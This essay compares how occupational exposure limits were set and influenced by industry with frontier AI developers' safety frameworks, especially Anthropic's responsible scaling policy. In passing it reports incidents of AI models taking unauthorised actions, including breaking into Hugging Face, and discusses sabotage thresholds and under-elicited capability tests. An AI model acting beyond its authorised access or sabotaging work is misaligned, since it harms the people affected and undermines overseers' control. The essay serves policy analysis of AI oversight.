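The Dutch arrangement also has a narrow scope, because since 2007 employers have had to set their own limits for most substances. A company that does so judges both the health evidence and its own costs. The EU similarly distinguishes indicative limits, which are meant to reflect health alone, from binding limits, which also consider feasibility. Even with separate committees, scientists may hesitate to propose a very low limit if they expect employers to reject it, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

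### Vinyl chloride in 1974

A standard-setting body that considers feasibility has to rely on forecasts, and the companies that would pay to comply with a limit usually know the most about the cost. Vinyl chloride is the best-known case of such forecasts being wrong.

The liver cancer among PVC workers came to light in January 1974, when the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that several employees at a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of it. Page and Munsing point out in *Occupational Health and the Federal Government* that four workers at the plant had died within five years, when the whole country had about 21 such deaths a year. OSHA's limit for vinyl chloride was then 500 ppm. The agency cut it to 50 ppm in April as an emergency measure, proposed a limit of no detectable vinyl chloride in May, and settled on an average of 1 ppm in October.

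Manufacturers said they could not reach such levels. A study for their trade association estimated that OSHA's proposal could eliminate as many as 2.2 million jobs and $90 billion in production, assuming the country would have to stop making PVC. OSHA's own consultants also doubted that 1 ppm was achievable. OSHA went ahead, but allowed respirators where other controls fell short. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1975, ruling that the agency could require technology that did not yet exist.

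Most manufacturers met the limit within about two years. Some of the highest exposures had occurred when workers climbed into the reactors to scrape off hardened plastic. Companies developed coatings that stopped the plastic from sticking and water jets that cleaned the reactors without workers having to go inside. They also captured escaping gas and used it to make more PVC. Goodrich licensed its methods to competitors, and PVC production continued to grow. By later estimates, the industry spent roughly a quarter of the $1 billion or so that OSHA's consultants had predicted.

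### Predicted and actual costs

In *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's forecasts for eight rules, including the one on vinyl chloride, with what happened after the rules took effect. OSHA had expected the cotton dust rule to cost textile companies about $280 million a year, but it actually cost about $83 million. Mills had been replacing old machinery with faster equipment, which also produced less dust. The formaldehyde rule cost foundries about half of what OSHA had predicted because they could switch to resins that gave off less formaldehyde.

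OSHA made these estimates itself, so industry exaggeration doesn't fully explain the errors. Its analysts tended to calculate the cost of adding known equipment, such as fans and enclosures, to existing plants. Once a limit is binding, engineers look for cheaper methods, some of which also save materials or labour.

However, the review doesn't show that companies always exaggerate. Eight rules are a small sample, and OSHA issues only rules that it believes industry can meet. If a company is right that a limit is impossible to meet and persuades the agency, the agency drops or weakens the limit, so nobody can later compare the company's forecast with an outcome.

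Some of the costs were also real. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for lead from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. More than a decade later, many of the smelters that recycle lead from old batteries still could not meet the limit through ventilation and other engineering controls, and had to rely on respirators. Some smelters had closed, though low lead prices and environmental rules contributed. OSHA eventually accepted that foundries with fewer than 20 workers could not afford to reach 50 micrograms with engineering controls, so it requires them to reach only 75 that way and lets them use respirators to make up the difference. Workers in a small foundry may therefore depend on respirators at concentrations that a larger foundry would have to reduce through engineering controls, even though lead is equally toxic in both.

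A prediction that something is impossible is most doubtful when nobody has yet had to try it. It deserves more weight after companies have tried for years, as the lead smelters had, or when it comes from someone who wouldn't have to pay.

### Anthropic's two sets of safeguards

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has resembled the Dutch system in separating what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table summarises the July 2026 version.

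| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply those protections to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detection and response | Make that argument for well-funded groups too, which will probably require much stronger security |
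| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring, and on the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither hostile states, the developer's own staff nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

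For the first and third thresholds, Anthropic also expects to meet its industry recommendations, but it gives no guarantee. The difference matters most for automated research. The recommended safeguards for that threshold would have to restrain even the company's chief executive, and would probably require security at about Level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 4 is meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, and Anthropic does not promise to reach it alone.

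Anthropic also considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply with them, but rejected the idea because it would have defeated the purpose of the levels. The company deserves credit for avoiding the mistake of the early TLVs, which presented practical compromises as safe levels.

The company also had some outside support for its claim that the highest levels were out of reach. In a report the company cites, RAND concludes that the top level of security, designed to withstand the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND doesn't have to pay for that security, so its judgement is more credible than a developer's. But it concerns the top level, whereas Anthropic's recommendations mostly refer to the one below.

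In the Netherlands, one body judges what would be safe and another judges what is feasible. Anthropic makes both judgements itself and also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The public can see how the safeguards it considers safe differ from those it considers feasible, but can't easily tell whether the company could have done more.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic bases the change on a collective-action problem, in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others do. It fears that a careful company that stopped alone would let less careful ones set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research. In June 2026 it added that a credible slowdown would need several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another's compliance. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are much easier to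 hide than missile silos, according to Quartz (2026).

OSHA's idea of feasibility avoids this problem because it covers a whole industry. Every American PVC manufacturer had to meet the 1 ppm limit, so none could undercut its domestic rivals by leaving workers exposed. The question was whether the industry could survive if all its members complied. Anthropic considers what one company can do while its competitors may be doing less, which will usually be a much less demanding standard. If Anthropic's argument is right, it mainly supports binding rules.

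The argument also assumes that the company that pauses is safer than those that overtake it, that its competitors would not slow down as well, and that by delaying it would lose a lead it would have used well. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

Events later in 2026 gave some evidence about how much delay was feasible for a single company. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions, becoming the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to disclose such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work, though no incident had forced it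 to. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

A company acting alone can therefore delay for weeks, but that doesn't show whether it could wait the year or more that much stronger security might take. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first is about feasibility. The other two are reasons he wouldn't want a halt even if everyone could agree on one. A policy that combines them with feasibility makes it harder to tell what the company could do from what it would prefer.

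### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy includes three promises that depend on other developers. Two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
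- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing then, but it hasn't committed to it. If the race is as Amodei describes it, the first promise would rarely apply. The second requires strong evidence about every competitor at the frontier, so a single careless or secretive company could prevent it from taking effect. Anthropic has no right to inspect a rival's safeguards the way an OSHA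 inspector can sample the air in any factory.

These promises may soon matter, because Anthropic has told investors that it has met the automated-research threshold. Zinner notes that in the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models behind that forecast or say when they will arrive, so outsiders can't tell whether it will "imminently" have a highly capable model.

### Marginal risk

A developer can also justify going ahead by pointing to its marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose four companies offer equally dangerous models that together create a 1% chance a year of a catastrophic attack. If one company withdraws its model, attackers can use the other three, and the chance may stay close to 1%. Each company can then truthfully argue that its model adds almost no risk, and all four stay on the market.

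Exposure limits avoid this by applying to the air a worker breathes, whatever the source. If four leaking machines each add 0.5 ppm of benzene, the worker is exposed to 2 ppm, twice the legal limit, and the employer can't excuse any one machine by arguing that it adds only 0.5 ppm.

Anthropic has set conditions for using the argument. If the company believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution to that risk, it has to publish more about its decision. It must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some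 of the directors, must agree to it, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

These conditions would make casual use of the argument embarrassing, and the Trust is somewhat removed from the managers who want to release the model. But the conditions don't cap industry-wide risk. With enough signatures and explanation, Anthropic could release a model while acknowledging that the total risk was unacceptable.

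OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 addresses the same problem. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

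The last condition helps, but it sets a low minimum when a competitor has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk has the weakness of any marginal argument, since it becomes easier to meet once dangerous models are already available. OpenAI at least starts from its full requirements and has to justify lowering them, whereas Anthropic starts from a more modest plan and promises to do more only under certain conditions.

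### Promises that companies won't keep

Anthropic's earlier policies worked more like OpenAI's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended the exception to cases where any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause was always conditional, but the condition was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding.

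Critics object most to the loss of that promise. As Williams and Freund explain, a company that had publicly promised to pause would have faced damaging publicity, and perhaps new regulation, if it had released a dangerous model anyway. An actual pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. Reporting a high risk and then justifying the release is unlikely to have the same effect. Other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may weaken their promises without publishing anything in return. And Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

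Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some of this reaction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledged that Anthropic was moving away from the impression of "hard commitments", but argued that it had always been able to revise them. That is accurate, though it doesn't excuse the company for letting people believe otherwise for more than two years.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change but came to support it on balance. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception later, which would encourage it to understate the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third because a promise a company won't keep gives the public false reassurance.

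They are right that an openly weaker policy is better than a strong one that nobody means to follow. But their three options leave out some intermediate ones that they suggest elsewhere in the analysis. Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or spending on safety, or required the board to approve any model above a certain capability. Neither would have depended on competitors. The company could also have promised to pause for a fixed period, such as two months, if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. The delay it later chose suggests that such a pause would have been feasible.

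Since then Anthropic has added a few measures of this kind. It now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models, although it calls the waiting period experimental. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company also met one of the goals in its published safety plan, almost three months early. The goal was an automated system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. When Anthropic set the goal in February, it had only "moderate confidence" of success. One early finish proves little, but it allows the kind of comparison between forecast and outcome that the Office of Technology Assessment made for OSHA.

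Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers them by proposing laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development for all frontier developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of that programme but doubts the strategy behind it. Anthropic hopes to raise standards by setting an example while leading the field. Mowshowitz objects that this also encourages its rivals to build more powerful systems faster, and that even Anthropic's own standards remain far too low.

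A regulator that took up Amodei's proposals would need its own estimate of what stronger safeguards require. Developers could help by publishing a forecast of the money, staff and delay needed to reach RAND's Level 4, and later reporting the actual figures.

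## How industry has influenced the limits

Companies that must comply with a limit often control both the evidence about the hazard and the figures on cost. For most of the twentieth century, American chemical manufacturers knew more than anyone else about what their products did to workers, and the ACGIH's committee relied on them to share what they knew. In 1988 Castleman and Ziem, two independent consultants on occupational health, examined how much of the committee's evidence came privately from companies.

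### Unpublished letters and telephone calls

Castleman and Ziem read the ACGIH's published reasons for every chemical on its 1986 list, fewer than 600 in all. They counted 104 substances for which an unpublished company letter, report or telephone call seemed important to the limit or to the decision on whether the substance caused cancer. For 15 of these, the committee had cited nothing else. The count depended on their own judgment of what was important, and they expected other experts to produce slightly different lists.

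Castleman and Ziem could obtain few of the original documents. In 1985 New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for whatever they had sent the committee about 67 chemicals. Nine companies sent old papers or commented on their work. Dow Chemical, the company concerned for 33 of the chemicals, sent nothing. The ACGIH had no files to offer, and its board refused access to the committee's minutes. Even with old government files, Castleman and Ziem found written copies of far less than half the material.

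When a document was found, the committee's summary was sometimes more favourable than the original. The ACGIH wrote that industrial experience with catechol, an irritant, had "been good over the years", but the manufacturer's letter described three years of production and "a few mild toxic reactions". For one iron compound, the ACGIH reported that a DuPont experiment on six rats had "caused no fatalities". It did not mention that the testicles of all six had shrunk, though it is unclear whether DuPont ever told the committee. B. F. Goodrich was the source for a statement that zinc stearate dust had harmed nobody in the rubber industry, but the company later said nobody had done an organised study of the workers.

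Other companies sent better evidence, and the committee acted on both kinds.

| Substance | What a company supplied | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|
| Trimethyl phosphite | Mobil: a study of eye damage in 179 workers, with measured exposures | Raised the limit from 0.5 to 2 ppm in 1982 |
| Dimethyl sulphate | DuPont: an unpublished cancer study of 143 workers, which did not follow those who had left | Cut the limit from 1 to 0.1 ppm in 1977, still ten times Germany's |
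| Ethylenimine | Dow: a second-hand account of a telephone call about 144 German workers | Took it off the list of animal carcinogens after 1974 |
| Tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive | DuPont: a report that workers exposed above the limit had close to normal lead levels in their urine | Decided in 1968 to raise the limit from 0.075 to 0.10 mg/m³ |

Castleman and Ziem chose their cases to illustrate corporate influence, so the cases can't show how common it was. But the decision on tetraethyl lead is hard to defend. In October 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's foremost medical expert, had written to the committee's chairman that he would not risk putting workers in the conditions that the existing limit allowed. In January 1968 the committee announced that it was considering a lower limit. A DuPont employee then supplied information dated 1 April, and at a meeting over the next two days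 the committee decided to raise the limit instead. In its published reasons, the ACGIH never mentioned that the man who supplied the information worked for DuPont.

### Company scientists on the committee

In 1970 the committee began to bring in company scientists. V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow, became a "liaison member", with his colleague Theodore Torkelson as alternate. James Morgan, a hygienist at DuPont, joined in 1972. The ACGIH listed such people as consultants and said they had no official vote, but the committee asked them to draft the case for limits on their own companies' products. *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (Castleman and Ziem, 1994), a follow-up based largely on committee minutes, lists more than 40 Dow products assigned to Torkelson and 20 DuPont products assigned to Morgan and a colleague.

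The ACGIH answered that the full committee approved every limit. But a single meeting could cover 20 to 30 substances, the members were unpaid, and they never received all the supporting studies in advance, so few of them could have checked a draft thoroughly.

Company scientists sometimes argued for lower limits. In 1961 Torkelson and his colleagues published animal experiments in which vinyl chloride had effects at 100 ppm, and they recommended a limit of 50 ppm, a tenth of the ACGIH's. The ACGIH's committee proposed that figure on the advice of Robert Scala of the oil company Esso. Early in 1966 its chairman, Stokinger, discussed the plan with 50 company representatives at the Industrial Hygiene Foundation, a research body that industry had set up. They told him that 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson himself then suggested waiting for more experience. The committee left the limit at 500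 ppm until 1971, then lowered it to 200 ppm.

The delay mattered because OSHA adopted the ACGIH's 1968 list. If that list had included the 50 ppm limit, the legal limit would have been a tenth of what it was when the liver cancers among PVC workers came to light in 1974. The lower limit might not have prevented all the cancers, since animals developed similar tumours at 50 ppm. Dow's representatives said the company had set an internal limit of 50 ppm in 1961, but according to Castleman and Ziem, it knowingly exceeded that level.

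Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and longtime member of the committee, complained about such differences when he retired in 1975. He told Stokinger that most industry representatives had recommended some limits that were far too high, in many cases "much above the action levels used in their own plants". He was particularly surprised by the limit for ethylene glycol, used in antifreeze, which was set at 100 ppm, a concentration that volunteers at rest had found intolerable within minutes.

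Part of the difference may have been a safety margin, because a company that wants to stay below a limit has to aim lower. But an internal limit is good evidence of what a company believes, since the company has to pay to meet it. Paustenbach and colleagues estimate that perhaps more than 40 American firms eventually set such limits, beginning with Dow, DuPont and a few others in the 1960s. Most kept them private. Castleman and Ziem suspected that managers feared publishing them would lead to lawsuits and tighter regulation.

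### The committee's defenders

The committee's defenders replied that only industry had the data. Stokinger had argued in 1969 that industry had "the sole responsibility to develop data on its own products" because government lacked the facilities. Castleman and Ziem largely accept this account of the period. Until 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards in most workplaces, state agencies had little money or power, and university researchers depended on companies for funding and access. In 1964 Stokinger published a list of planned changes to prod companies into sending evidence, and their replies led to 9 of the 23 limits added that year.

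The shortage of data explains why the committee turned to companies, but not why a chemical's manufacturer had to draft the limit or why the committee relied on reports that nobody else could check. The companies also chose what to send. In a 1966 memo quoted by Castleman and Ziem, DuPont called it "particularly important" to report evidence to the ACGIH where it thought a limit was too low. Under such a policy, the evidence as a whole would push limits upwards even if everything a company sent was accurate.

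Other defenders vouched for the people involved. William Christensen, who had just left the ACGIH's board, called the 1988 article "biased" in a letter in *From Our Readers* (Purcell, Sinclair and colleagues, 1988). He wrote that people generally believed that nobody who stood to profit influenced the final decisions. *ACGIH* (Hamilton, 1996), a post to an online discussion group, quotes a 1990 editorial in which the toxicologist Dennis Paustenbach pointed out that committee members had invited criticism and described their approach in more than 50 scientific papers. He thought that people in 1990 would consider them "zealots or a fringe group" for protecting workers.

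That may fairly describe many members, and Elkins's letter shows that some resisted industry. But sincere people can reach the wrong conclusion if interested parties select their evidence. The ILO Encyclopaedia takes a middle position, acknowledging that industry often produced and paid for the data, which the public could not see, but adding that professionals still widely respect the limits as guidelines.

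By 1994 the ACGIH had removed the references to unpublished company information and cited only published studies, so readers of the new edition could no longer tell which limits had depended on that information. Castleman and Ziem objected that the ACGIH had rewritten its reasons for the limits without reviewing the limits. The committee revised its published reasons for many substances in 1991, but for 85% of them it had not examined the limit in the previous five years. During the rewriting, one member came across data on ethylene oxide and recommended a review of its limit, but was outvoted.

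Neither article proves that limits drafted by company scientists were higher than they would otherwise have been. One test would be whether an independent body such as NIOSH criticised those limits more often than the others. Castleman and Ziem list the 98 ACGIH limits that NIOSH considered too permissive in the same table as the company-drafted ones, but they don't calculate this. Roach and Rappaport's finding that limits tracked what industry was already achieving fits Castleman and Ziem's account, but committee members could have deferred to industry without any company asking them to.

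### Asbestos

A poor limit could survive without companies hiding the evidence against it. The ACGIH based its asbestos limit, 5 million particles per cubic foot, on the publicly available 1938 survey of textile mills. The survey had found early to moderate asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in workers with less than 50 million "particle-years" of exposure (concentration multiplied by years exposed). A worker exposed at the limit would reach 50 million particle-years in ten years.

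Egilman and Reinert argue in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that the asbestos limit was known to be inadequate when the ACGIH first proposed it. Critics attacked it severely between 1946 and 1968, but the ACGIH reissued it every year and didn't change it until 1971. By 1964 it was clear that nearly half of asbestos insulation workers were dying of occupational cancer or asbestosis, although their average exposure was of the same order as the limit.

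Several members of the committee had ties to asbestos companies during those years. Arthur Vorwald, a member from 1951 to 1956, directed a laboratory that did research for asbestos manufacturers. In 1951 he published his predecessor's studies but left out the experiments in which asbestos had caused lung cancer in animals. Paul Gross, who joined in 1964 and chaired the subcommittee on dusts, did confidential research for the manufacturer Johns-Manville. In 1969 he secretly gave three asbestos companies drafts of a report by a government committee on which he also served.

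These ties are well documented, but it is less clear how much they affected the limit. Egilman and Reinert blame scientific indifference as well as corporate influence. That seems right, since any member of the committee could have done the ten-year calculation from the published survey.

### The chromium study

OSHA holds public hearings and can ask companies directly for evidence, but it can still miss important studies. *Selected science* (Michaels, Monforton and Lurie, 2006) describes how this happened with hexavalent chromium, which companies use in plating and pigments. The legal limit of 52 micrograms per cubic metre dated from 1943, when a standards body chose it to prevent holes in the wall between the nostrils, without considering lung cancer.

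In 1996 consultants outlined a plan to help the industry "forestall" a stricter rule, partly by reanalysing data from a government-funded study that had not yet been published. The industry paid for such work through its trade association's lawyers, which helped keep the work confidential. It also commissioned a study of four plants with relatively low exposures, two in the United States and two in Germany. The researchers wrote in their proposal that combining the plants was crucial because earlier studies had covered too few workers to give clear results.

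The researchers delivered their report to the industry in September 2002. In October 2004 OSHA proposed a limit of 1 microgram and asked for any studies of workers with low exposures, including new data on one of these plants. Nobody in the industry sent OSHA the report. The researchers published the American and German results separately, and analysed the German ones differently.

| Average exposure (micrograms per cubic metre) | Odds of dying of lung cancer in the four-plant report | Odds in the later German paper |
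|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 1 (comparison group) | 1 (comparison group) |
| 1.2 to 5.8 | 4.9 (95% range 1.5 to 16.0) | Included in the comparison group |
| 5.8 or more | 20.2 (6.2 to 65.4) | 6.9 (2.6 to 18.2) |

The new grouping hid the result that mattered most to OSHA by putting workers with about five times the odds of dying of lung cancer in the comparison group. The American paper covered only three lung cancer deaths, too few to show much, and the researchers had followed fewer than half the workers for 20 years. The paper appeared weeks before OSHA stopped accepting evidence, and three trade associations cited it. The German paper reached the agency after the deadline.

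The researchers explained that a journal had rejected the German results and that the German plants had measured chromium in urine instead of air. But they had analyzed the plants together in 2002 despite that difference, and neither reason explains why the industry kept the full report from OSHA. Michaels and colleagues discovered the report only because the Industrial Health Foundation, which had arranged the study, went bankrupt, and the court filings led them to people who had the documents. The foundation had also hosted Stokinger's meeting about vinyl chloride, under an earlier name.

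The four-plant study was also weak in places. Its estimates had wide ranges, and the overall excess of lung cancer was statistically significant with one set of comparison death rates but not with another. One of the critics, Lurie, worked for Public Citizen, which had petitioned OSHA for a much lower limit. Even so, the documents show that the industry withheld relevant evidence while OSHA was asking for it.

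It is harder to show that this changed the limit. Michaels and colleagues gave OSHA the report in June 2005, and the agency set the limit at 5 micrograms the next year on grounds of feasibility. That figure falls within the report's middle exposure group.

### Lawsuits and the use of limits in court

The ACGIH went 62 years without a legal challenge to its limits, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Then producers and users of the mineral trona sued to stop the ACGIH from publishing a limit, and manufacturers of heat-resistant ceramic fibres challenged another limit as unreasonable. In November 2004 a solvents association, later joined by the National Mining Association and others, began a broader case. EHS Today's *Judge Upholds Right of ACGIH to Publish TLVs* lists the four substances involved as 1-bromopropane, copper, silica and diesel exhaust. Karmel (2008) explains in *The Threshold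 Limit Values Controversy* that the plaintiffs wanted a court to ban publication of the limits and award them damages for disparagement of their products.

A judge dismissed three of the four claims against the ACGIH in March 2005. The plaintiffs' lawyer still said he was "very satisfied", and the ACGIH called the case an attempt to bully it, according to EHS Today's *Industry Groups Fighting ACGIH 'Very Satisfied' With TLV Decision* (2005). Ergoweb reported that the court dismissed the last claim on 6 May 2008.

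The ACGIH won the lawsuit, but it took three and a half years. In the late 1980s its committee had a budget of $30,000 a year and spent most of it on travel to meetings. An organisation this small might avoid a controversial substance to escape another lawsuit, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Companies have also used the limits to defend themselves in court. A manufacturer sued by an injured worker could argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, because it had expected exposures to stay below the ACGIH's limit and everyone considered that limit safe. Castleman and Ziem trace this defence to 1935, when industrialists facing huge claims for lung disease met to plan a response. One aim was to establish "authoritative and approved standards" for dust that would serve as a defence against injury suits. The meeting led to the founding of the Air Hygiene Foundation, which later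 became the Industrial Health Foundation. The defence gives manufacturers a reason to want high limits set by a respected body.

### The same routes in AI

AI developers control the evidence even more completely than chemical companies did. A university can buy benzene and expose rats to it without asking the manufacturer, but it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. After release, outsiders usually get the model with its safeguards switched on, which can hide its capabilities. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment have already limited what the public can learn. Companies may have good reasons for redactions, such as security, and Anthropic's don't show that it suppressed a result to avoid a threshold. Developers have also disclosed embarrassing incidents, as OpenAI did after its model broke into Hugging Face.

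Dow's toxicologist drafted limits for Dow's products, but other people had to approve them. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, and its own managers decide whether a model has crossed them. "Capture" doesn't quite describe this arrangement, because the word usually means steering a standard-setting process towards the interests of those it is meant to restrain, and there was no independent process to steer. For example, nobody independent had to agree when Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons.

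Developers also share guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They know things about testing that a regulator would take years to learn. Stokinger made the same argument about chemical companies. But guidance on testing can matter as much as the thresholds. If testers make less effort to elicit a model's abilities, fewer models will cross a threshold, even if its wording stays the same. The Forum could therefore influence how strict thresholds are in practice, though this isn't evidence that it has weakened them. Its guidance would matter more if a government adopted it unchanged, as OSHA did with the ACGIH's 1968 list.

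Money and access could also influence evaluators. Developers choose who examines their unreleased models, and an evaluator that publishes harsh conclusions may worry that it won't be invited back. METR's public comments about Anthropic's redactions suggest that such worries don't always keep evaluators quiet, but an evaluator that had softened its conclusions probably wouldn't say so.

Lawsuits over thresholds are less of a concern for now, because a developer has no reason to challenge a threshold it wrote itself. A private standards body that set thresholds developers disliked could be sued, as the ACGIH was.

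Thresholds could also become a legal defence. After an attack, a developer might argue that it could not have foreseen the harm because its model had stayed below the threshold for dangerous capability. A court would have good reason to distrust a threshold the developer had written itself, but one from a respected industry body would be more persuasive, as the industrialists of 1935 expected their dust standards to be. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch could provide this defence even if it also improved testing.

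Most of the evidence of influence on exposure limits comes from private letters, minutes and court files that critics obtained years or decades later. AI companies published their first frameworks only in 2023, so the lack of similar documents is weak evidence that developers have behaved better. Regulators could make Elkins's comparison much sooner by checking what a company tells the public against the standards it uses internally or what it tells investors. They could reasonably start with Anthropic's two statements about its automated-research threshold in November 2026.

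### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics of AI regulation make the opposite accusation, that leading developers want strict rules to keep newcomers out. Axios reported that when Amodei proposed legislation for frontier developers in November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

The economic reasoning is sound. Much of the cost of testing, security and legal advice is the same however many customers a company has, so it is a greater burden on a small one. OSHA recognised a similar problem when it relaxed its engineering requirements for small foundries that worked with lead. Established companies that help to write a standard can also base it on what they already do, leaving newcomers to catch up.

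Chemical companies mostly pushed for higher exposure limits, as did the representatives Elkins complained about. The chromium industry spent years resisting a lower limit. But those limits applied to plants that the companies already owned, whereas an AI law could also burden competitors that don't yet exist. A strict rule can also benefit a company that is ready for it. Goodrich, for example, licensed its vinyl chloride controls to competitors.

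The main answer to Sacks is that the costs of such laws can fall largely on the leading companies. SB 53, for example, exempts a new company whose models all fall below its compute threshold, and a start-up that can pay for a larger training run can probably pay for tests. Amodei also wants limits on the pace of development, which would delay Anthropic's own models. If lawmakers applied those limits only to the most capable models, competitors could catch up while the leaders waited, but the leaders would keep their lead if the limits slowed every developer equally.

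Anthropic's stake in a strict law and Dow's stake in a high limit don't prove either proposal wrong. Each has to be judged against what people without a stake in it would recommend. Anthropic does somewhat better on Elkins's comparison, because it recommends stronger protections for the whole industry than it promises to adopt alone, whereas the chemical companies recommended weaker limits than they used themselves. Anthropic could still be acting out of self-interest if it expects to meet the stronger requirements before its competitors do.

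Sacks and the critics who think developers' thresholds are too lenient could both be right about the same law. If a law required expensive reports from every developer but let the largest ones write the thresholds, it could keep newcomers out while allowing dangerous models onto the market.

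## Independence, openness and conflict-of-interest rules

To keep industry from steering their decisions, organisations that set exposure limits have restricted who may vote, published their reasons and announced changes in advance. Outsiders can now check much more of the process than Castleman and Ziem could in 1988, but it is harder to show that these rules changed the limits.

### The ACGIH's rules

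Members of the ACGIH's committee now serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. They must declare their interests, and a member with a conflict over a substance should not write the case for its limit or vote on it. The rules don't exclude company scientists altogether. A company that wants the committee to use an unpublished study must let the ACGIH cite it and give copies to anyone who asks, which addresses the private letters and telephone calls of earlier decades.

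Before adopting a limit, the ACGIH places it on a list of intended changes, usually for about a year, and invites comments. In 1990 it proposed cutting its benzene limit from 10 ppm to 0.1 ppm, but in 1997 it adopted 0.5 ppm. Because the ACGIH had published the proposal, anyone could see that the adopted limit was five times the proposed one and ask why. But advance notice doesn't guarantee balanced comments, since chemical companies can pay toxicologists to write them, which most workers can't afford to do.

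Many of the ACGIH's limits have fallen since it tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. It cut beryllium from 2 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.05 in 2009, and hydrogen sulphide from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in 2010. Researchers had also learned more about both substances by then, so we can't tell from these cuts what the rules contributed. A fairer test would use substances for which the evidence had hardly changed.

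### Germany's MAK commission

The German Research Foundation appoints the members of the MAK commission for their expertise, and they don't represent employers, unions or ministries. Some have worked for chemical companies. The commission has its own conflict-of-interest rules, publishes a detailed justification for each value, and takes comments on proposed changes.

The commission's limit for fine, insoluble dust is some evidence that a panel of scientists sets different limits from a committee that includes employers. In 2011 the commission cut its limit to a level equivalent to about 0.75 milligrams per cubic metre for typical mineral dust. The government's Committee on Hazardous Substances, which includes employers and unions, then lowered the legal limit from 3 milligrams to 1.25, still above the commission's level. The commission's figure probably helped to bring the legal limit down.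 But only the government's committee had to consider what companies could achieve, so the gap between the two limits doesn't measure the effect of independence.

### From SCOEL to the chemicals agency

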